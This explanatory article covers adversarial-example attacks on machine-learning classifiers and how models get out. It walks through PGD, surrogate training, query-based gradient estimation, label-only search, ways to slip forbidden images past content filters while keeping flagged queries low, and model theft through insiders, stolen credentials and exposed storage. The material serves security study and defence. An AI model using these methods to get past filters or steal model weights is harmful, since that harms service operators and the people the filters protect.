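# How black-box models become white-box: insider leaks, reverse engineering and adversarial examples

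## What black-box and white-box access mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. For example, a model may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, though it still looks like a dog to a person. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks, and researchers have since made them for road-sign recognition, face recognition, speech transcription and malware detection.

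Both 2013 methods required a copy of the model under attack. Developers therefore have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep a model secret and let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs. How much protection secrecy gives depends on what an attacker can do without a copy and how likely the attacker is to get one.

### Classifiers, weights and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers as input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. Many online services return the scores as well as the label. A model's architecture is the set of operations it performs and their order. Its weights are the numbers in those operations that training sets. Together they determine what the model computes, so anyone who has both can run the model privately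 and get the same outputs as its owner.

Anyone who has both can also compute gradients. Training relies on a loss, written L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The developer calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each number in the *input* changed a little. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It contains one number per pixel, whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel makes the model do worse or better. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers.

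Researchers limit how far an attacker may change an input with a perturbation budget, written ε, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace a photo of a dog with one of a cat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε. For images, this distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. Common tests allow a change of up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and up to 4 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

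The budget is a convention for measurement, and real attackers don't have to stay within it. Someone disguising malware only needs the program to still run and do its damage. Carlini and colleagues grant that the small-change setting is highly limited, but argue that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands small changes can still fail under those conditions.

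### Degrees of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, or knows which public model the developer started from.

Definitions of black-box and white-box access vary. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, and NIST calls an attacker who has the weights but not the training data "gray-box". This difference hardly matters for making adversarial examples, because the gradient depends only on the architecture and the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for an attacker with no direct access to the model. *Obfuscated Gradients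 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticized papers for using the same words for slightly different threat models, which are statements of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a system is safe against black-box attacks therefore means little until its author says how many queries the attacker may send and whether the replies contain scores or only the top label.

The boundary is also not firm, because an attacker who can query a black box may soon learn enough to make it a grey one. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained thousands of small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed in number of layers, training method, share of the data used and other attributes. They then trained a second model to predict these attributes from a classifier's outputs alone. With 100 queries, it predicted twelve attributes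 correctly 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. Knowing the architecture family in turn improved adversarial examples. Digit classifiers are a simple case, though, and the second model had learned from classifiers much like its targets.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest way to use the gradient is to take one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed changing every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

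x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each component of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. It became the standard white-box attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train and to test their networks. Its formula is

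xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the input after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection that keeps the input within budget. The attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if any pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest value allowed.
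5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then try again from other random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to ε = 0.3 on handwritten digits, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and took 40 to 100 steps. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels and took 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels each.

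They treated PGD as more than one attack among many because they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. They based this on restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several sample images. The runs ended at many different altered images but at nearly the same loss. The experiment cannot rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

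Step 2 uses the weights to find a direction. An attacker without them has to get the direction from a surrogate model that the attacker owns (a transfer-based attack) or from the target's outputs on many trial inputs (a query-based attack).

### What the weights are worth

A small example shows how much the right direction matters. Suppose a filter computes a score from 1,000 inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

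It blocks a message when s is above zero. Every weight is +0.5 or −0.5, b is a constant, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.01.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 5.0. An attacker who does not know the weights might choose each direction by coin toss. Each change still moves the score by 0.005, but about half raise it and half lower it. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √1000, or about 0.16.

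Suppose the message starts with a score of 2.5 and the filter converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The filter then rates the message 92% likely to be malicious. The informed attacker lowers that probability to 8%. A typical random attempt changes it by about one percentage point, and would have to shift the score by about sixteen standard deviations to bring it below zero.

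According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the informed shift generally grows as ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. The random shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With equal-sized weights, knowing them therefore multiplies the shift by about 32 at 1,000 inputs and by about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a square-root relation of this kind for linear classifiers in general. Partial knowledge also helps. The same paper shows that an attacker who can search for the worst change only within a random 1% of the possible directions needs a change about ten times the minimum size.

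A linear model on real data behaves much like the example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. A one-step attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false, because the networks were markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example therefore explains why direction matters in a linear model, but it doesn't fully explain why adversarial examples exist. The nonlinearity also helps explain why PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, since a direction that was right at the start may be wrong a little further on.

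### Recovering the model from its answers

The attacker who was tossing coins has a better option if the filter reports its score. The filter returns b for an input of all zeros, and b plus one weight for an input with a single 1 and 999 zeros. Repeating the second query with the 1 in each position gives all the weights. After 1,001 queries, the attacker has white-box access to the exact model without any leak and can make the full shift of 5.0.

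In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that recovering a linear model with d inputs takes d + 1 suitably independent queries, and no fewer, because the model has d + 1 unknowns. Returning probabilities instead of raw scores gives no extra protection, since the attacker can undo the logistic formula. On a range of public data sets, the team recovered such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time.

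They also attacked harder targets, including a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. An attacker does not need to recover every weight. For a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns, about 41,000 queries produced a copy whose output probabilities were very close to the original's. When the model returned only labels, without scores, the attack still worked but needed up to a hundred times as many queries.

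All of these models were small or simple by today's standards. In a deep network the equations are no longer linear, and the solver can find a model that only resembles the target. The rule of about one query per unknown does not hold for a network with many millions of weights, though every informative answer still reveals something about the model.

### Two claims that sound alike

The statement that black-box attacks are nearly as easy as white-box ones can mean that attackers often succeed without having the model. It can also mean that the model often does not stay secret, so the attacker gains white-box access. Either claim can be true without the other.

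*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard their weights closely. It describes transfer-based attacks as the most realistic and threatening kind. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes attacks made without access to the model as weaker and existing defences against them as reasonable, but says that for a valuable enough model, a server breach is often a matter of "when, not if". Both papers start from their assumptions about secrecy rather than deriving them from a count of leaked models.

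In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, attacks made without a model's weights reduced its accuracy, but by less than attacks made with them. The targets were networks trained to resist PGD. The attacks with the weights used the target's own gradients, while those without used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy with the same architecture and training. On CIFAR-10, a 7-step attack cut accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% with the weights and to 64.2% without them, about three fifths of the drop. On handwritten digits, a longer attack cut it from 98.8% to 89.3% with the weights and to 95.7% without them, about a third of the drop. When the adversarial examples came from an ordinary network without the protective training, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only to 86.0%. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that known black-box methods in general carry no guarantee of success.

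Whether a model stays secret depends on people, servers, software and hardware, and attack success rates on CIFAR-10 don't measure that. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) noted that white-box access is "not always unrealistic", since developers ship models to smartphones, where attackers may reverse-engineer them. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) found that models released on devices as black boxes still contain their architecture and weights. Recovering a model through queries is also evidence that secrecy can fail, because the attacker ends up with a copy despite using only the public interface.

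The evidence for each claim has to be judged separately, and the two require different defences. Limiting queries slows an attacker who relies on the target's answers, but it doesn't stop one who already has the weights. Encrypting the weights on a phone may delay their theft, but it doesn't weaken an attack developed on another model.

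## What an attacker can do without the model

An attacker who has no copy of a model has to use either a transfer-based attack, which needs a surrogate that resembles the target, or a query-based attack, which needs many answers from the target. A defender therefore has to make each one harder in a different way.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Early transfer-based attacks relied on the attacker having a large labelled data set like the one used to train the target model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can get the labels from the target instead. The method needs only the target's top label for each input.

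1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as 100 images of handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. For each image, use the surrogate's gradient to find a direction in which its output changes quickly, and add a copy of the image shifted a small step that way.
5. Return to step 2 with the larger set.

Step 4 concentrates the queries where the target's labels are likely to change. When the team used random noise to pick the new images, the surrogates failed to learn. The image set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

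The team tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on their data without revealing its architecture. The classifier was 95% accurate and their best surrogate only 81%, but the classifier still mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on that surrogate. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, and the classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the examples made on it. Against digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach mislabelling rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

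A surrogate doesn't need to be very accurate. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred about as well as those from surrogates with 71%. The surrogate's architecture mattered more. In one comparison, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across architectures, and the largest drop came from leaving out convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image models. Papernot and colleagues nonetheless call the effect limited.

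These rates come from an easy setting. Handwritten digits are simple, and the attacks on the three companies' services allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 77 of 255 levels. Common tests on photographs allow changes of up to 4 or 8 levels.

A surrogate also helps against models whose own gradients are misleading. Some defences flatten the loss around each training image, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. A one-step attack using the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, while examples made on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. A low white-box success rate can therefore mean the test used a weak attack. When the team trained the classifier with ε = 0.3, both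 attacks succeeded about 1% of the time.

### Why adversarial examples carry over

The 1,000-input filter in the previous section shows how good a surrogate has to be. An attacker who knew the sign of every weight could lower the filter's score by 5.0. Suppose instead that a surrogate has the right sign for a share p of the weights. The changes based on correct signs lower the score and the others raise it, so the score falls by

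5.0 × (2p − 1)

With p = 0.5, the attacker is again choosing at random and gains nothing on average. With p = 0.6, the score falls by 1.0, about six times what a typical random attempt achieves. With p = 0.75, it falls by 2.5, just enough to bring the message in that example to the filter's threshold, so a surrogate can be useful even when it is wrong about a quarter of the weights.

For neural networks, the equivalent question is how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarize earlier work that attributes transfer to this alignment, how strongly the target reacts to small changes in its input, and how much the loss used to make the examples varies. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the targets'. Cox and Bunzel also cite evidence that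 adversarial examples fill large connected regions rather than isolated points. Two models' regions can overlap, and an example in the overlap fools both.

### How often adversarial examples carry over

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer-based attacks under the same conditions. In most tests, they used the public classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate and altered 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. They then tried the images on seven other undefended classifiers.

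The plain iterative attack, which is essentially PGD without the random start, fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time, but the other seven models only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but every other model more often (11.9% to 54.6%). The extra small steps evidently exploited peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other models did not share.

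Most of the better methods try to prevent this overfitting. Some average the gradient over several steps. Others resize, shift, rotate or mix the image before each gradient calculation, so the change must work on many versions of the image. An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the success rates against four transformers, which have a different design, from 14.5–28.1% to 32.2–67.5%. The best single-surrogate method, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, fooled the seven other models 90.6% to 98.8% of the time.

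Those last figures come from favourable conditions. The budget was four times the usual one for ImageNet, the surrogate and the targets were trained on the same public photo dataset, and any wrong label counted as success. Steering a model to one chosen wrong label is harder. The method that scored above 90% scored only 13.0% to 34.3% on that task, although the best method for it reached 41.5% to 93.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did no better than older ones left out of the original comparisons.

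In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the models instead. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. Pretraining is the general training a network receives before a developer adapts it to a task. They used each detector to alter 2,000 fake images with two attacks, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels, and tested the altered images on the other 59. This gave 3,540 source-target pairs per attack.

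One attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The other, CW-EOT, looks for a change that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisy. AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time on the detector used to make the examples and an average of 7.21% of the time on other detectors. For CW-EOT, the rates were 99.96% and 19.52%.

Adversarial examples made against one detector were much more likely to fool a similar detector. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the source and target detectors shared a characteristic, with the other measured characteristics held fixed.

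| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad architecture family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Pretraining matters to defenders because many developers start from a public pretrained model. An attacker who guesses which one can build a surrogate from the same model, even if the developer keeps every later step secret.

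The averages are low, but Mamede and colleagues found that for 96.37% of images, at least one version made on another detector fooled the target. When they excluded every source detector that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes, the figure was still 64.48%. These are upper bounds, because an attacker doesn't know in advance which version will work. But with those sources excluded, each image has only 60 or 80 versions, depending on the target, so an attacker who can submit them all and see the results can reach the 64.48% bound.

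The detectors performed only moderately well. On a mixed set of fakes, they ranked a fake above a real image about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The team trained each configuration only once, so some differences between pairs may come from randomness in training.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

A query-based attacker can do without a surrogate if the target returns scores. To find out how a score g depends on one input value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount δ and queries the model, then lowers it by δ and queries again. The slope is approximately

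[ g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ) ] / 2δ

where eᵢ means "change only value i". Repeating this for every value gives an estimate of the whole gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD in place of the real one.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one gradient estimate takes 301,056 queries, and a ten-step attack takes about three million.

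An attacker can use fewer queries by changing many values together. If the attacker splits the values into 100 groups and raises or lowers a whole group at a time, one estimate takes 200 queries, but it is much coarser because it gives only one average slope for about 1,500 values. If the true slopes are equal in size and random in sign, following the average slope of each random group of k values achieves about 0.8/√k of the shift that the full gradient would give. For groups of 1,500 that is about 2%, which is still about eight times what a random change typically achieves. Real images are more favourable to the attacker, who can choose groups or directions to suit the relation between neighbouring pixels.

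In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues measured the trade-off between query count and success rate on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. A single-step attack using the full gradient estimate took 6,144 queries and succeeded 86.0% of the time. Estimating the gradient over random groups of eight values cut the queries to 768 and the success rate to 66.8%. Over ten steps, the gap in success rate almost disappeared, because the attacker could correct a coarse direction at the next step. The full estimate succeeded every time with 61,440 queries, and the grouped estimate succeeded 99.0% of the time with 7,680.

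The team also attacked Clarifai's commercial filter for sexual images, which returned confidence scores. They succeeded on 20 of the 21 images they had chosen, with about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. The sample is small, but the team knew nothing about the filter's training data.

Returning less precise scores helps until attackers adapt. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded a model's probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time, but they kept the attack settings unchanged. An attacker who expects rounding can make larger test changes to the input, so that the rounded scores change, or use a method that needs no scores.

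### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only a model's top label can still find where that label changes. If a filter blocks an image, the attacker can pick a direction and measure how far the image has to move in that direction before the filter lets it through. A binary search finds this distance to within a thousandth of the search range in about ten queries. The attacker then alters the direction slightly and checks whether the boundary is now closer. Repeating these steps shrinks the change to the image until it is within the allowed size.

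*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later work cut the number by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. In the paper's comparison of several such attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one called RayS reached a median change of 8 brightness levels with a median of 328 queries. RayS moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and searches only for the right pattern of ups and downs, flipping one rectangular block at a time. It needed about 1/900 as many queries as the naive gradient estimate above, and it didn't use scores.

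### A black-box attack with a guarantee

Unlike the attacks described so far, the method in *Contract And Conquer* comes with a proof that it will succeed within a fixed number of rounds, under stated assumptions. It combines a surrogate with queries to the target:

1. Label about 300 images close to the chosen one by querying the target, and train a small surrogate on them.
2. Make an adversarial example on the surrogate and try it on the target.
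3. If it fails, add it to the training set with the target's label and retrain the surrogate.
4. Restrict the next search to a smaller region around the failed example, and return to step 2.

The proof relies on two opposing requirements. After each failure, the surrogate must agree with the target at the failed example by at least a margin m. Its outputs can change by at most γ per unit of distance, so within a distance of m/γ it must keep giving the same label. But the proof also assumes that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the surrogate inside the shrinking region. Once the region is smaller than m/γ, both cannot be true, so the attack must have succeeded on the target before then. If the region starts with radius r and shrinks by a factor t each round, this takes at most about

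ln(rγ/m) / ln(1/t)

rounds. With t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and rγ a hundred times m, the limit is about 460 rounds.

The guarantee depends heavily on the second assumption and no longer applies if the attack on the surrogate fails in any round. It also does not ensure that the change will be small by the usual standards. In tests on 100 ImageNet images per target, the method always succeeded, with about 490 queries per image. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.12 to 0.17 of the brightness range, or roughly 31 to 42 levels. Several older label-only methods also succeeded on every image when the target was a ResNet-50, but they used slightly more queries and made larger changes. The practical gain was therefore a smaller change for a given number of queries.

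### Learning how the target was built

Queries can also help an attacker choose a better surrogate. Oh and colleagues predicted a digit classifier's attributes from its outputs with an average accuracy of 73.4%, which rose to 80.1% when they designed the query images for the purpose. When the target had more layers than any classifier they had learned from, the method kept about 80% of its advantage over chance.

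Hiding the scores removed most of this information. Accuracy fell to 39.5%, not far above chance, with ordinary images and only the top label. But a specially designed image could still reveal some attributes through a single label. One image revealed with 94.8% accuracy whether a classifier used max-pooling, a common way of shrinking an image inside a network.

Oh and colleagues repeated the exercise on 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families. With 100 queries, they identified the family 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. They then made adversarial examples using other members of the predicted family, and the target mislabelled 85.7% of them. The rate was 82.2% for examples made using a mixture of families, so identifying the family helped only a little. Knowing the exact model raised the rate to 100%. The classifiers also mislabelled about 30% of the same photographs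 unaltered, so the attack did not cause all of these errors. Knowing the exact architecture or the pretraining probably helps more than knowing the family, given the differences Mamede and colleagues found.

### What queries cost the attacker

A query limit stops only attacks that need very many queries. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day, the ten-step attack with full gradient estimates would take more than eight years for one image. With 100 groups it would take two days, and RayS could typically finish on the first day. An attacker with several accounts would need less time.

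The content of the queries may matter more than their number. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr point out that many classifiers exist to catch forbidden material, and that an attacker trying to get a forbidden image past one keeps submitting images that it flags. Each flagged query can lead to a suspended account, whereas an ordinary upload costs almost nothing. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

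cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries and Q_flagged those that the classifier flags, c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. In their tests, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries made by existing label-only attacks. For RayS it flagged 244 of 328. If a service closed an account after ten flagged uploads, the attacker would need about 25 accounts to disguise one image. Attacks that estimate gradients from scores probably fare worse, since nearly all their queries are small variations on an image that the filter still blocks.

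Attackers can also reduce the number of flagged queries. Finding the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval gets about half the queries flagged. An attacker can instead start from a version that the filter accepts and move towards the forbidden image in small steps until a query is flagged, which marks the boundary. This takes many more queries, but only one is flagged. With variants of this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries, which would bring the 25 accounts down to 10 or 12, but 2.1 to 3.4 times more ordinary ones. It also worked against a commercial filter. For attacks that limit the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, the stealthiest version needed at least 350 times more ordinary queries. The team considered such attacks worthwhile only if one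 flagged query is as bad for the attacker as about 1,000 ordinary ones.

A service can also look for repetition, since most query-based attacks send hundreds of nearly identical inputs and few legitimate users do. The service can store a short fingerprint of each recent input, chosen so that near-copies have similar fingerprints, and slow or block a user when too many match. It has to compare inputs across accounts because, as Papernot and colleagues note, several users can divide the queries among themselves. An attacker can respond by cropping or distorting each copy, though this makes the answers less reliable, or by waiting until the service deletes old fingerprints.

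Other attacks are harder to detect by looking for similar queries. Oh and colleagues needed only 100 ordinary and quite different photographs to identify a model's architecture family. Papernot and colleagues' method of training a surrogate is easier to notice because six rounds can produce 64 variants of each starting image, although successive variants differ by a tenth of the brightness range. An attacker who already has a suitable surrogate sends no queries before the finished adversarial example.

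### When secrecy slows an attacker

Secrecy is most useful against an attacker who gets only a few attempts and has no model like the target. Among the deepfake detectors, an adversarial example from a randomly chosen source model failed at least four times out of five on average. If each failure leads to a closed account or a human review, the attacker may give up or be caught. Secrecy also helps more when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer than when any wrong answer will do.

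Keeping the weights secret protects little if the attacker can query the model for scores as often as necessary. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist iterative attacks. Their attack succeeded 57.3% of the time with the weights and 54.6% of the time without them, using 61,440 queries per image. A query limit would have widened this gap, but a developer cannot enforce one on a device that the attacker owns and can disconnect from the network.

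Secrecy also gives little protection to a model that closely resembles a public one. If a company adapts a public pretrained network using public data, an attacker can do the same, create adversarial examples with the resulting model, and try them on the company's service. Limiting queries to the service hardly hinders this attack.

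## How insiders and breached servers let a model out

An attacker may also be able to copy the model itself. A model kept on a server can leak through the staff who work on it, stolen passwords, badly protected storage, customers who hold their own copies, or suppliers whose software runs alongside it.

What an attacker gains depends on which parts of the system they could reach. The weights and architecture together give white-box access. Code alone usually reveals the architecture and how the system prepares its inputs, which is grey-box access. Training data lets an attacker train a surrogate on the same examples as the target, which helped adversarial examples transfer between the deepfake detectors. Many systems also have a threshold, the score above which they block a message or raise an alarm, often stored as a single number in a settings file. The threshold gives no gradient, but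 an attacker who also has the weights can check offline whether an altered input will get through.

A model's architecture is harder to keep secret than its weights. RAND, a US research organization, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the architecture contains much less information, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer can take it out of the building by memorizing it. Defenders should therefore be cautious about assuming that an attacker knows nothing about the model.

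### Staff with legitimate access

Engineers and researchers may have access to a model's weights, code, training data and settings through their jobs, so one person can sometimes take everything. The best-documented recent case involved documents taken by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

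Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says the information in the case covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and also mentions chip blueprints. The case shows how an insider can take files, but it is not an example of a leaked model because these were trade secrets, not model weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the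 ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though the uploads continued for almost a year.

An employee who steals a model often leaves records, but they can look like records of ordinary work. A log entry for opening the weights may be the same whether a researcher is running a test or making a copy. A large upload to a personal account stands out more. Copying the weights to a USB stick leaves nothing in the network logs, though the computer may record it.

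The employee may not know who is receiving the material. RAND notes that a spy can pose as someone who shares the employee's cause, such as making AI companies more open or slowing AI progress.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker with an employee's password or access key can reach whatever that employee can reach. That may include the weights, code and threshold if the employee maintains the model, while a salesperson's account may include none of them. But attackers often use one account to get into another. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which attackers exploited software on an employee's home computer that was missing a fix released more than two years earlier. They then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material.

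Requiring a second proof of identity helps, but RAND describes a phishing service, sold for $400 a month, that gets past common forms of this check. Physical security keys resist such attacks better.

An attacker who signs in with an employee's credentials appears in the logs as that employee. The theft becomes visible only if someone notices an unfamiliar device, an odd hour or an unusual volume of downloads.

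Microsoft's own security testers have shown how such access leads to adversarial examples. The exercise is in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The target was an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists finding a valid account and taking data out among the team's steps. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the ATLAS record, describes what came next:

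1. The team used the target model and its data to make adversarial examples offline.
2. It reached the live model through an exposed interface.
3. It submitted the examples to check that they worked on the live system.
4. It replayed them and achieved its aim of disrupting the service.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what appears to be the same exercise. The model assigned hardware to customers' requests, and the adversarial examples were requests that overloaded the system. In this account, the team rebuilt the system from some of its training data, which would make the offline copy a surrogate, whereas in the ATLAS record the team had the target model itself. In both accounts, the team searched for adversarial examples where the service's owner could not watch. A monitor that checks for hundreds of similar queries would have received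 only those from the final checks and the attack.

In a second ATLAS exercise, MITRE's testers attacked a commercial face-identification service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, they used valid accounts, ran code through the service's interface, and carried out a physical attack meant to make the service return a wrong identity of their choosing. A valid account lets an attacker use and study the service but doesn't provide a copy of the model.

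### Exposed storage and forgotten copies

Confidential data can leak without a break-in. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of it through an access token that opened more storage than intended. RAND lists backups of employees' workstations, passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages among the contents. It does not list model weights, but an attacker can use passwords and keys to get into other systems that store weights.

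The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which store packaged software ready to run. Of these, 70% let outsiders change the contents. The company also found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. A package for a working classifier often contains the weights, code and settings, so a single download can give full white-box access. Nobody knows how many of the models attackers took.

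Extra copies create the same problem inside an organization. RAND mentions backups, copies that researchers meant to delete, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). A late checkpoint may be almost as useful to an attacker as the finished model, because its gradients are likely to be similar, and security staff may not know it exists.

Exposed storage may leave the least evidence. There is no record of who downloaded what unless the owner had turned on access logging, and even then the log may contain only an internet address or the shared token. The owner may therefore have to treat the model as stolen without ever finding out whether it was.

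### Copies held by customers and partners

The two best-known leaks of complete models began with copies that the developers had shared. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Meta had already published the architecture, so anyone who downloaded the weights had the complete model.

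In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. RAND refers to the two incidents when it says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked.

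A partner who runs the model on its own machines needs the weights, the code to run them and often the threshold, but usually not the training data. If someone later copies the model from those machines, the developer's logs show only the authorized delivery. Any record of the copying is on the partner's systems, where the developer may not be able to see it.

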